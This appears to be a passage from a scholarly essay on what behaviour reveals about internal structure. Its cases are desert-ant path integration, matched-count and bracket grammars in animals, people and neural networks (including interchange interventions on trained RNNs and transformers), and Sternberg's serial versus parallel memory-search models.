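Brooke-Wilson nevertheless doubts that behaviour, even together with matching brain activity, can establish what a system represents. For example, people might do well on a visual test of mass by relying on surface texture, since rocks look different from paper, without representing mass visually. Similarly, before 2006, ants that ran home 10 metres might have been tracking metres, seconds or strides, any of which would have had the structure of numbers under addition. The stilts experiment distinguished between these possibilities. So we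 can learn the form of the states from behaviour before we know which quantity they stand for. Identifying the quantity takes an experiment in which the candidates would lead to different behaviour.

### Is isomorphism too cheap?

The mathematician Max Newman raised a general difficulty for structural claims in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. If we can choose the relations freely, we can find any structure in any collection with enough members. Saying that a brain contains something isomorphic to the natural numbers would then mean only that the brain has enough parts or states.

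Hilary Putnam later used a similar idea to argue against computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises his conclusion as the claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton under a suitable mapping. For example, a stone lying in the morning sun gets warmer every second, so its physical state keeps changing. If we label its states in successive seconds "0", "1", "2", "0" and so on, the stone implements a counter that repeatedly runs from 0 to 2.

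The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the stone has gone through only one sequence of states. A machine that counts presses must also be one that would have stayed in the same state if nobody had pressed, and the mapping for the stone does not show what would have happened in that case. Ma and Kanai develop this reply in a defence of computational theories of consciousness. They argue that a single trajectory fits many computations, whereas a mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories. They require a computational property to survive any relabelling of the system's variables that preserves their structure, and to affect how the system responds to interventions. They grant that scientists choose how to divide a system into variables, but that choice can still be wrong, because the predicted effects may not appear when somebody disturbs the system.

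This reply works well for the ant. The groups of states in the derivation are defined by all the walks the ant might take, rather than being labels attached to one recorded walk. Every stride has to lead from one group to the correct next group, even on walks that nobody observed. Moving an ant to another place or lengthening its legs tests these conditional claims.

However, the reply does not rule out a simple mechanism. An ant could store the direction of every stride in a list and work out its position only when it wanted to go home. Its lists would map onto two-dimensional coordinates for every possible walk, with many lists for each position, so the ant would have the required structure without keeping a running total. A walk of one kilometre takes about 77,000 strides, so with directions recorded to the nearest 10 degrees the list would need some 400,000 bits, compared with about 36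 for two running coordinates. Piantadosi and Gallistel propose to choose among candidate neural structures by physical considerations such as information density, stability and energy use, which count heavily against the list. But these considerations are additional premises about nervous systems and cannot be inferred from the ant's route home.

### An odometer with errors

No real ant meets the conditions of the proof. In the 2006 experiment, half of the ants with normal legs searched within a range of 2.40 metres. An excursion of 1,200 metres takes about 92,000 strides, and every ant must fail at some distance.

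The finite limit is the easier problem, because Piantadosi and Gallistel's claim is conditional and we can weaken the condition and the conclusion together. An ant that measures distance correctly up to 92,000 strides needs only about the first 92,000 numbers. Allowing imprecise estimates does not greatly reduce the number of states a deterministic ant needs. If equal strides are its only input, then once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat the same sequence of states, and so confuse long distances with shorter ones. An ant whose estimates only had to be right to within 10 per cent would still need about 75,000 states to cover 1,200 metres.

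This conclusion changes if the ant updates its count partly by chance. In 1978 the computer scientist Robert Morris published a method of approximate counting in which a counter moves up only some of the time, and less often the higher it gets. With this method an ant could estimate 92,000 strides with a typical error of 10 per cent using only about 400 states. Its behaviour after 50,000 strides would differ very slightly, on average, from its behaviour after 50,001, so a perfect record of its behaviour would still separate every distance, even though nothing inside the ant would correspond to most of those distances. The flashing lamp raised the same problem, because it needed infinitely many classes but had two internal states. To defend the stronger conclusion, one would have to show that the ant's own updating is close to deterministic and that the errors arise mainly in its senses or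 legs.

Systematic errors, by contrast, need not affect the structure. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, report that desert ants underestimate how far they have walked, and increasingly so on longer trips. If an ant searches after 9 metres when it should go 10, and after 17 when it should go 20, it still has different states for the two distances, and another stride still leads from each state to the next. The error is only in how the ant converts those states into homeward running.

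Lee and Kim also mention errors on walks with two straight legs and a turn between them, which are a bigger problem for the argument. If an ant that reaches a place by a sharp turn sets off home in a slightly different direction from one that walked there directly, then the two walks leave the ant in different states even though they end at the same point. Ordinary vector addition would then be an idealisation of what the ant does. One could still defend it in the same way as the claim that a calculator adds, but the recorded behaviour would no longer prove it.

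### The dispute over memory

In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2021) starts from the same behaviour but makes a much stronger claim, that the ant's brain must contain a read-write memory of a kind neuroscientists have not yet identified. To keep track of its position for an hour, an ant has to add up displacements in a store that does not leak, and when it finds food it has to copy the current total elsewhere for later use. Gallistel thinks firing neurons cannot be this store, any more than the lights in a phone's screen are the phone's memory. He suggests molecules inside neurons, perhaps strands of RNA. He estimates that updating the ant's location for an hour would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, while a single nerve impulse can use about 100 million.

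Gallistel mistakenly assumes paces of one millimetre, which gives a million updates per kilometre. Strides of 13 millimetres give about 77,000, but this correction only reduces each stored number from 20 binary digits to 17.

In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, the philosopher Christopher Mole answers an earlier version of the argument. Gallistel and King had criticised a 1997 neural network model of dead reckoning, which has more than two billion connections in just one of its seven arrays of neurons. They objected most strongly to the model storing quantities by sending activity round a loop of neurons. If each trip round the loop multiplies the stored quantity by 0.99, and the activity makes ten trips a second, only 37 per cent of the quantity remains after ten seconds.

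Mole replies with a 2008 model by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues, which has 5,151 neurons and 5,187 synapses. It works as follows:

1. Thirty-six neurons, one for every 10 degrees of the compass, indicate the ant's current heading. The neuron for that heading makes a partner neuron fire at a rate proportional to the ant's speed.
2. Each partner neuron has a column of 100 memory cells. Every time it fires, each cell in the column has a 5 per cent chance of switching on, and it then stays on. The number of active cells in a column therefore indicates how far the ant has walked in that direction.
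3. To find the direction of the whole journey, the network compares the 36 totals. Each of its output neurons receives strong excitation from one column, weaker excitation from neighbouring columns and inhibition from columns on the opposite side. The most active output neuron wins, and home is the other way.

On the recorded paths of real ants, the model's direction was off by about 20 degrees, comparable to the ants' own error. The model needs no trigonometry or coordinates. Mole discusses one weakness in its memory, which is that neurons are known to keep firing for tens of seconds at most, while an ant may be out for tens of minutes. Mole suggests passing the pattern round a loop before it fades. Since each cell is either on or off, the loop only has to keep every signal above a threshold, and small losses do not build up as they would with a continuous quantity.

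The column also soon stops registering distance. If each cell has a 5 per cent chance of switching on at each firing, half the cells are on after 14 firings and about 95 of the 100 after 60. Mole suggests adding cells for longer paths, but the proportion of cells that are on would rise just as fast in a larger column. Longer paths would instead require a lower probability, or firings that each represent a longer stretch of the walk.

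An exact version of the model, without the randomness and the limited number of cells, would not refute Piantadosi and Gallistel, because it contains the structure they infer even though no part of it holds a coordinate. In this version, every column keeps an exact total. An ant that has walked 5 metres north and 5 metres south has two partly filled columns, and an ant that never left the nest has none, but both are at the nest, so different totals can correspond to the same position. If we treat each total as an arrow in its column's compass direction and add up the 36 arrows, we get the ant's position. Adding further strides to the columns changes this sum exactly as it changes the position, so the mapping from the columns to two-dimensional coordinates is a homomorphism.

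The model does cast doubt on the claim that dead reckoning requires undiscovered molecules. Mole concedes that the model has something like a memory stack, which partly vindicates Gallistel and King, and he suspects that they are right about more sophisticated kinds of cognition. But he argues that ordinary neurons may be enough for the ant. That seems fair, at least for the direction home, since Bernardet and colleagues did not develop the part of the model that would give the distance.

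### One home vector, several circuits

Other researchers have proposed different circuits for the same behaviour. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, base their model on the anatomy of the central complex, an insect brain region that receives compass and visual-flow signals. With small hypothetical additions, the model can also store vectors to food and take novel shortcuts. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, combine path integration with a bank of independent landmark memories, and a separate motivation network influences which of them are active.

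The home vector can also have different formats. An ant's brain might store how far north and east the ant is from the nest, or a distance and an angle, and the structural claim is compatible with both. Each format can be converted into the other, so they are interchangeable unless there is noise. An error of one degree in a stored angle makes the ant miss the nest by 17 centimetres from 10 metres away and by 1.7 metres from 100 metres away. An error of half a metre in a stored east–west coordinate makes it miss by half a metre from any distance. For mathematical reasons, Gallistel expects ants to store north and east coordinates, while Lee and Kim report that a model that stores distance and angle fits the ants' errors well.

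We can infer more than this from behaviour if we look at its errors. A popular proposal for the ant's distance memory is the bump attractor, a row of neurons in which neighbours excite each other and more distant neurons inhibit each other. This keeps a single bump of activity in place, and its position along the row represents the distance. Schwanitz (2022), in *Can the Insect Path Integration Memory be a Bump Attractor?*, describes how Ioannis Pisokas and Matthias Hennig compared this proposal with experiments in which researchers held ants captive for various periods before letting them run home. To keep the bump as steady as the ants' memory, the network needed about 47,000 neurons, while a fruit fly's whole brain has about 200,000.

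Longer-lasting activity in each neuron might reduce that number, but there would still be a second problem. A bump drifts at random, so captive ants should overshoot as often as they undershoot, but real ants increasingly stop short the longer they are held. A bump attractor and a leaky store could have the same formal structure in an ant tested immediately, yet they would produce different errors after a few hours' captivity. Ruling out the bump attractor depends on assumptions about how neurons drift and how many an ant can spare, so the inference to a mechanism relies on physiology as well as behaviour.

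### Would recordings settle it?

One could instead record from the ant's brain to see which circuit is there. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this approach on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods.

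Jonas and Kording first removed each transistor in turn. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 1,565 cases the removal had no effect. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for just one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they perform simple operations that aren't specific to that game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although their function was not directly related to brightness. A statistical method for tracing the flow of information found several real connections on the chip and missed others. Another method recovered the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording thought that even this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

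This is a good reason to doubt that more neural data will be enough without an idea of what to look for, and Gallistel's programme supplies one. If behaviour shows that an ant adds vectors, researchers can search its brain for states that combine as vectors do. Jonas and Kording similarly remark that someone with a good understanding of binary code might be able to find an adder on the chip by controlling the inputs and outputs of a small region.

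The study doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide to structure, though. The simulated chip only booted its games and received no input from a player, so its "behaviour" was a fixed sequence that a film could have reproduced. Anyone who inferred the chip's structure from the screen would have done worse than the people who studied its transistors. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that removing transistors might have been much more informative if the chip had run simpler programs, each exercising a single operation. The ant experiments have this advantage, since walking 10 metres down a bare channel uses little besides the compass and the odometer.

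### The simplest description

Piantadosi and Gallistel present their approach as an objective way to determine which theory of a physical system is best. Which theory is best depends on what makes one description simpler than another. If simpler means having fewer states, the choice of notation doesn't matter, because the minimal machine is unique up to isomorphism. But for an ant that has never walked more than 92,000 strides, the machine with the fewest states is one that stops counting or starts over somewhere beyond that number, because a counter that can go on forever has infinitely many states.

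To infer the natural numbers from a finite record, we have to prefer shorter descriptions, and "add one at every stride" is shorter than a table with 92,000 rows. But the length of a description depends on the language. A language of finite tables cannot express an endless counter. The rule for updating a position is short in northward and eastward coordinates, where we add two pairs of numbers, and longer with a distance and an angle, where we need square roots and cosines. The two rules would be equally short in a programming language with a built-in operation for adding vectors.

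The best answer comes from the theory of algorithmic complexity. The lengths of a theory's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If two theories differ enough in complexity, the choice of language doesn't affect which is simpler. This helps against absurd rivals, such as a table of every walk an ant might take. It does not help much when both rivals are only a line or two long, because a translator is longer than either. For example, one theory might give the ant a counter with no upper limit, and another a counter that starts again after a million strides. No ant has walked far enough for its behaviour to distinguish the two.

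## Matched-count strings in birds, monkeys, people and networks

Besides the ant, *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* analyses a system that processes strings of symbols of a kind common in research comparing species. The best-known of these strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Linguists write this set as aⁿbⁿ. We can build every string in the set by starting with ab and repeatedly inserting another ab in the middle. English has a similar construction, though people find it hard to follow. For example, inserting "the dog chased" into "The cat ran" gives "The cat the dog chased ran".

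This is centre-embedding, a form of recursion, in which a unit contains a smaller unit of the same kind. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion is the only uniquely human part of the language faculty. If animals could learn aⁿbⁿ, that would count against the proposal, so several research groups tried to teach them.

### How many states the strings need

No finite automaton accepts all the strings in aⁿbⁿ and nothing else, for the same reason that none can reproduce the box with a red and a blue button. Three b's complete a correct string after aaa but not after aaaaa, so the automaton must be in different states after aaa and after aaaaa. The same is true of any two different numbers of a's, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

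A machine with an unlimited counter can recognise matched-count strings. It adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and accepts the string if the count ends at zero and no a came after a b.

If n never exceeds some limit N, however, a finite automaton with 2N + 2 states is enough. It needs N + 1 states to track the number of a's so far (from 0 to N), N states for the number of b's still to come once the b's have begun, and one for strings that have already gone wrong. It therefore needs eight states for n up to 3, ten for n up to 4 and 42 for n up to 20. Every experiment stops at some n, so evidence for a counter has to come from testing whether a subject trained on short strings also accepts longer ones and rejects near misses such as aaabb.

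The near misses are important because a much simpler rule, "some a's, then some b's", accepts every string in aⁿbⁿ. This rule needs only four states, however long the strings are. It also accepts aaabb, so an experiment can distinguish the two rules only if it tests strings with unequal counts.

### Tamarins and starlings

Fitch and Hauser (2004), in *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, played strings of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. A woman spoke the a syllables and a man the b syllables. Ten monkeys heard aⁿbⁿ strings for 20 minutes one evening, and another ten heard (ab)ⁿ strings, such as abab, in which the voices alternate. In both cases n was 2 or 3. The next morning each monkey heard four new strings of each kind, and Fitch and Hauser recorded whether it looked towards the loudspeaker, as monkeys tend to do when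 a sound is unfamiliar.

The monkeys that had heard alternating strings looked in response to 72 per cent of the violations and 34 per cent of the consistent strings. Those that had heard aⁿbⁿ looked in response to 29 per cent of the violations and 31 per cent of the consistent strings, so they apparently did not notice the violations. Undergraduates who had listened for less than three minutes scored 93 per cent on the alternating strings and 85 per cent on aⁿbⁿ.

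The students could tell the two grammars apart without counting, because the voice changes once in an aⁿbⁿ string and at least three times in an alternating one. Unequal strings such as aaabb would have shown whether they were matching the number of a's to the number of b's, but Fitch and Hauser took all their violations from the other grammar. According to *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020), people in later experiments also failed to notice when a string had the right numbers of a's and b's but they were paired in the wrong order.

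Fitch and Hauser knew that success could not prove much, because a more complicated finite-state grammar can always generate a limited sample of aⁿbⁿ. They put more weight on the monkeys' failure, which they attributed to a computational limit. But the failure doesn't show that tamarins are restricted to finite-state rules, because a very small finite-state automaton can detect the difference they missed. In abab, a man's syllable comes before a woman's, which never happens in aⁿbⁿ, so an animal could have noticed the change just by tracking which voice follows which.

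Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, used intensive training instead. They built songs from recordings of a starling's rattles (a) and warbles (b), and rewarded birds for responding to one pattern, aabb or abab, and not responding to the other. Nine of 11 starlings learned the task, after an average of about 30,000 trials. Gentner and colleagues then tested the first four to reach a stable level of performance and scored them by d′, which is 0 if a bird responds equally often to both patterns. A d′ of 1 means about 69 per cent correct for a bird with no bias towards responding.

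The four starlings averaged 1.08 on their first hundred trials with new songs, so they had not just memorised the old ones. They had trained only on n = 2, but scored 1.37 when n was 3 and 1.27 when it was 4. Gentner and colleagues also tested them on the unequal strings abbb, aaab, aabbb and aaabb, a control that the tamarin study lacked. The birds responded differently to these than to matched strings, which is evidence against their using the rule "some rattles, then some warbles". Other test songs, such as aaaa and abba, were meant to exclude rules based on only the first two or last two sounds.

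A finite-state machine with ten states can recognise every matched string up to n = 4, and Gentner and colleagues concede that some contrived finite-state grammar might explain their results. The starlings were also unreliable, responding correctly only around 75 per cent of the time.

### A finch that listened to the end

van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, trained eight zebra finches on the same two patterns, made from sounds in zebra finch song. The finches, like the starlings, coped with new examples of the same types of sound. Van Heijningen and colleagues then switched to types that the birds had not heard in training, while keeping the patterns. Seven of the eight had to learn the task again. They had probably learned what the songs sounded like overall, which is not a rule about order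 at all. Nobody had given the starlings this test.

The eighth finch passed, so it must have learned something more abstract. To find out what, van Heijningen and colleagues gave it and three other birds unrewarded test songs, 30 of each kind in a block. The eighth finch had learned to respond to aabb, and of the rules they compared, "respond if the song ends in bb" fitted its behaviour best. On average it responded to 20 aaabbb songs, 21 aaaabbbb songs and 23 bbbb songs per block, but to only one abab song. A bird following aⁿbⁿ would not have responded to bbbb, though the other three results are consistent with that rule.

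Another finch had learned the opposite task, responding to abab and ignoring aabb. It responded to 25 of 30 bbbb songs and 26 of 30 abba songs, but almost never to a song with two a's in a row. Ignoring songs with two a's in a row gave it nearly perfect scores on the longer strings.

Van Heijningen and colleagues argue that the starlings may have used similar rules. On average, the starlings could tell aaaa from abba (d′ = 0.99), as they would if some relied on the first two sounds. Different birds may also use different rules, which averages can obscure. These are good criticisms, but none of the finches' rules separates aaabb from aaabbb, since both begin with aa and end in bb. The unequal strings are still the best evidence that starlings matched numbers, at least up to four.

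### Brackets and stacks

Even a perfect score on aⁿbⁿ would not require a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The a's are interchangeable, so only their number matters. A stack is useful when the opening symbols differ. With two kinds of bracket, "( [" must be followed by "] )" and "[ (" by ") ]", but a counter would stand at 2 in both cases. Ten opening brackets of two kinds can come in 1,024 orders, and each order needs a different ending.

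Ferrigno, Piantadosi and colleagues used brackets to test 10 American adults, 50 American children aged three to five, 37 adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, and three rhesus monkeys. The subjects learned to touch four brackets in a set order, first { ( ) } and then { [ ] }. The monkeys took an average of 1,368 trials to learn each sequence. The test mixed in trials with the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which no subject had seen together before, and no order counted as wrong. Two of the 24 possible orders are centre-embedded, so a subject touching brackets at random would produce one 8 per cent of the time.

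| Group | Centre-embedded, such as ( [ ] ) | Crossed, such as ( [ ) ] |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93% | 7% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 22% |
| American children | 43% | 17% |
| Monkeys | 26% | 28% |
| Monkeys after two more lists | 25% | 10% |

The crossed orders are a control for a simple rule, "opening brackets early, closing brackets late", which should produce crossed and centre-embedded orders equally often. At first the monkeys' answers fitted this rule. After training on two more lists, they produced centre-embedded orders about as often as before, but crossed ones much less often. One of the three monkeys had switched to another simple rule, touching each bracket and then the one that had followed it in training, which gives [ ].

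A mixture of the two simple rules produces centre-embedding without a stack. *Sequences and animal intelligence* gives this explanation, from Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot, for a similar experiment on two crows, reported in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*. The closing brackets had a border, and the crows had learned not to begin with bordered symbols, so they started with two opening brackets, say ( and [. In training, ] had always followed [, so they pecked ] third, which left only ) for last.

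To address this problem, Ferrigno and colleagues gave their monkeys 30 lists of new brackets. They recorded the first five attempts at each list before they began rewarding only centre-embedded orders, so the monkeys could not have learned which of the new brackets followed which. The three monkeys gave 244 answers that were either centre-embedded or crossed. Of these, 135 were centre-embedded, which is only just distinguishable from an even split. One monkey, Beyoncé, accounted for most of the effect, with 34 of 50.

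Beyoncé's score shows that she had learned more than particular sequences. Ferrigno and colleagues also take it as proof that a monkey can use a recursive strategy. But with four brackets, she only needed to touch two opening ones, then the one that looked like a partner for the second, then whatever remained. This requires remembering only one bracket. With six, after ( [ { }, she would have had to remember that [ came after ( to choose ] next. The same objection applies to the people in this experiment, although we have other reasons to think that adults can match nested brackets.

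The children's results give slightly more support to a demanding strategy. Children who could repeat longer lists of digits produced more centre-embedded orders relative to crossed ones, though digit span accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation among 23 children.

### Counting with one unit

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, using the previous state and the new symbol. One unit of that state can count if it keeps its old value with a weight of 1, adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. It then holds 3 after aaa and returns to 0 after aaabbb. A second unit can check that no a comes after a b.

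Training is unlikely to produce a weight of exactly 1. If the weight is 0.99, the unit loses 1 per cent of its value at every step. After ten a's it holds 9.56 instead of 10, and it first reaches zero or below at the tenth b, which is correct. After 11 a's it also reaches zero or below at the tenth b, one too early, and after 100 a's it does so at the 49th. A network trained on strings with up to ten a's would have made no mistakes, so training would have done little to correct the weight. A weight of 0.999 would work up to 32 a's. Even with a weight of exactly 1, the count eventually fails, because a computer using standard 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 16,777,216 when it adds 1 to 16,777,216.

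How a network can count also depends on its design. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, keep every unit's value between −1 and 1, so all their counts must fit within that interval. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another common type, have memory cells whose values can keep growing.

### Number variables inside trained networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside networks that had learned a version of this task. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols and then a trigger symbol. It must then produce one response symbol for each demonstration symbol, followed by an end symbol. The task includes no names for the numbers. Grant and colleagues left out 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training. The networks they analysed scored above 99 per cent in tests that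 included these numbers, so they had not just memorised an answer for each number in training.

At least three programs would behave identically on this task. One counts up during the demonstration and down during the response, and stops at zero. Another counts the demonstration and response symbols separately and stops when the two counts are equal. A third recomputes its total at every step instead of storing it, counting each demonstration symbol so far as +1 and each response symbol as −1, and stops when the total is zero.

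To choose between them, Grant and colleagues ran a network on two strings, paused it partway through each, and copied part of its internal state from the first run into the second. For example, the first run might be paused after three demonstration symbols, and the second after one demonstration symbol, the trigger and one response, when it is about to stop. If the copied part holds a single count, the second run should then produce three more responses and stop.

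In an LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two units closely tracked the count, but copying their values gave the predicted output only 40 per cent of the time. No single unit held the count, so Grant and colleagues trained a rotation, which describes the same state along new axes, so that some of the axes would carry it. They fitted the rotation on 10,000 interventions, tested it on others, and scored a trial as correct only if every remaining symbol was right.

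The up-and-down counter described the recurrent networks very well when the task used three types of demonstration symbol and a different response symbol. Copying its count gave the predicted output 95 per cent of the time in GRUs and 99 per cent in LSTMs. Copying the variables of the program with two upward counts did so only 42 to 54 per cent of the time. When a more flexible linear mapping replaced the rotation, a single axis was enough to carry the count in more than 92 per cent of trials. These networks come close to the one-unit counter, except that they spread the count over many units.

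The networks still made copying errors, more often when the counts were large and when the two runs' counts were far apart. If the count were a fully discrete symbol, its size should not matter. People show similar effects in many number tasks, but the networks also had more practice with small numbers, which might explain their errors.

When the demonstration and response used the same symbol, the accuracy of the up-and-down count in GRUs fell to 37 per cent, even though the networks still performed the task almost perfectly. The more flexible mapping raised this to 99 per cent, but it also gave 97 and 98 per cent for the two upward counts. The up-and-down count is the difference between those two, so a flexible enough mapping can find either program in the same network. A high score shows that researchers can control the network through these variables, but they can't always tell from it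 which program the network runs. The flexible mapping did not fit every program. One that moved through the response at a pace set by the number scored 89 per cent.

### Transformers start again at every step

The transformers in the study did not keep a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced a two-layer transformer's entire internal state at one position, after the first layer, with the state from a different string. In 96 per cent of trials, the transformer still continued the original string. A recurrent network would have continued the other string, because its current state holds all its information about earlier input.

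Grant and colleagues also proved that these transformers could not have worked like the recurrent networks. Each layer of a transformer uses what the previous layer produced at earlier positions, so it can add only one step to a running total, and twenty steps would require twenty layers. The third program, which gives each symbol a value and adds up the values afresh each time, described the transformers better. Changing these values gave the predicted output in 80 to 88 per cent of trials, compared with 11 to 13 per cent for a running count.

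The lower figure came from transformers with information about each symbol's position, and these models probably relied partly on how far along the string they were. When Grant and colleagues scattered meaningless symbols through the demonstration, so that position no longer indicated the number, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

This method can also fail on long strings, but for a different reason from the recurrent network's leak. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the earlier symbols' values rather than a sum. With equal weights, the average is 1/39 after 20 demonstration symbols and 19 responses, but only 1/3,999 after 2,000 and 1,999. The network must distinguish that smaller value from zero to detect that one response is still missing.

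### Counter, stack or bounded approximation

The recurrent networks and the transformers gave the same answers, so the answers alone could not show whether either kept a count. Both still have the structure the Myhill–Nerode argument requires. The transformer is like the imaginary ant that stored its strides in a list. Its whole record of the string maps onto the right count, although no part of the network holds the total.

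Passing the test is therefore evidence of a bounded structure that can distinguish as many counts as the subject handles correctly. That number is 20 for the networks, and their success with numbers left out of training suggests that one mechanism covers the whole range. It is about four for the starlings, which make many errors. To infer an unlimited counter from these results, we have to prefer the shortest description, as we did with the ant. The leaking unit is a reason for caution, because "add one, subtract one" would be the simplest summary of its record up to ten but would be wrong at 11.

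The evidence for a stack is weaker. Strings in aⁿbⁿ cannot provide it, and the bracket lists were too short. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier finding that recurrent language models scored below chance on the embedded dependencies in nested sentences, where counting does not help.

A network that succeeds at a task suited to a stack may not be using one. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. A stack suits this task because the last letter in is the first one out. All ten copies of the network correctly reversed every new list in the test. The researchers then approximated the networks' internal encodings with a formula that ties each letter to a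 position and adds the results together. Replacing the real encodings with the formula's output hardly changed the networks' behaviour, so a set of numbered slots was enough to account for what the networks stored.

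## Memory search: two mechanisms with the same reaction times

Psychologists can measure how long people take to answer, but they cannot copy part of one person's memory into another's, as researchers did with the counting networks. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used response times to work out how people search a list they have just memorised.

### Thirty-eight milliseconds a digit

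In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed students a list of one to six digits, one at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. The eight students whose results Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the interesting differences were in their speed.

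Average response times rose in almost a straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit. The fitted line runs from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to 625 for six. In a second experiment, six other students used the same set of digits for many trials in a row, and the slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, which is called serial search. Each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The rest of the response time is spent seeing the test digit, pulling the lever and carrying out other steps that don't depend on the length of the list. At this rate people check 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can say them silently.

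The search also seemed to be exhaustive, continuing to the end of the list even after finding a match. Someone who stopped at the match would need 3.5 comparisons on average to find a digit in a list of six, but all six to be sure a digit was missing. The slope for "yes" answers would then be half the slope for "no" answers. But for lists of two to six digits, the slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds, which was within the margin of error.

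Sternberg pointed out that exhaustive search could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the comparisons. If a check takes 100 milliseconds, for example, six comparisons followed by one check take 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison and stopping at the match takes 483 milliseconds on average.

In parallel search, the alternative to serial search, all the comparisons start together. Sternberg considered a version in which they run independently and the person answers "no" when the slowest one ends. Longer lists would still take more time, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two, but each added item would add less time than the one before. If single comparisons average 38 milliseconds and their durations follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of two averages 57 milliseconds and the slowest of six averages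 93, with the sixth digit adding 6 milliseconds.

Other distributions give larger increases, but if the comparison times all have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slowest of n comparisons takes at most μ + σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) on average. The students' times rose too steeply for this limit, so Sternberg rejected independent parallel comparisons.

### Two searches, one formula

Sternberg's limit applies only if each comparison takes as long in a list of six as in a list of one. People may instead have a fixed capacity for making comparisons, which they divide among all the digits. The psychologist James Townsend and others showed around 1970 that parallel models with limited capacity can predict the same straight line as serial search.

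For example, suppose there are two digits, A and B, and comparison times follow an exponential distribution with rate u. The average time is then 1/u, and a comparison is equally likely to end in the next millisecond however long it has been running.

In the serial model, the person picks A or B at random, compares it at rate u, and then compares the other at rate u. The probability density for A finishing first, after time t, and B finishing a further time s later is

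½ × ue^(−ut) × ue^(−us).

In the parallel model, both comparisons start at once and share the capacity, so each runs at rate u/2. For A to finish first at time t, A has to end at that moment, with density (u/2)e^(−ut/2), and B has to be still running, with probability e^(−ut/2). B then gets the whole capacity and needs a further time s, with density ue^(−us). Multiplying these gives

(u/2)e^(−ut/2) × e^(−ut/2) × ue^(−us) = ½ × ue^(−ut) × ue^(−us).

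The two formulas are identical, and the same holds when B finishes first. The models therefore give the same distribution of times, with an average of 76 milliseconds if 1/u is 38 milliseconds. With n digits, each comparison starts at rate u/n, but the combined rate is always u. The average search time is therefore n/u, which increases linearly by 38 milliseconds per digit.

A parallel model with constant exponential rates cannot match every serial searcher. Suppose a serial searcher takes 30 milliseconds on average to compare A and 50 to compare B. The first comparison then ends sooner, on average, when the searcher starts with A. In the parallel model, the average time until the first comparison ends is the same whether A or B finishes first. But Sternberg's students pulled a lever only once, at the end, so their responses could not show when the first comparison ended.

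Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complained that many researchers still treated a rising straight line as proof of serial search. Some defended serial search as the simpler explanation, and others hedged with phrases such as "possibly serial". Townsend argued that a rising line mainly shows limited capacity. A flat line is more informative, since a serial searcher could produce one only by speeding up in proportion to the length of the list. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They added that researchers have often confused the order of processing with other properties, including capacity and the rule for when to stop.

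### Images, descriptions and offsetting changes

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that claims about mental representations have a similar problem. Psychologists were debating whether people think in images or only in propositions, which are descriptions structured like sentences. Some of the best evidence for images came from a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, in which people had to decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. They took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the drawings, which suggested that they were turning a picture in their heads.

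A system that uses descriptions can produce the same times if it processes them in the right way. Suppose it describes a shape by listing the length and direction of every line. If it turned the shape by adding the whole angle to every direction in a single step, the angle would not affect the time. But if it adds one degree at a time and each step takes 17 milliseconds, it will also need about a second for every 60 degrees.

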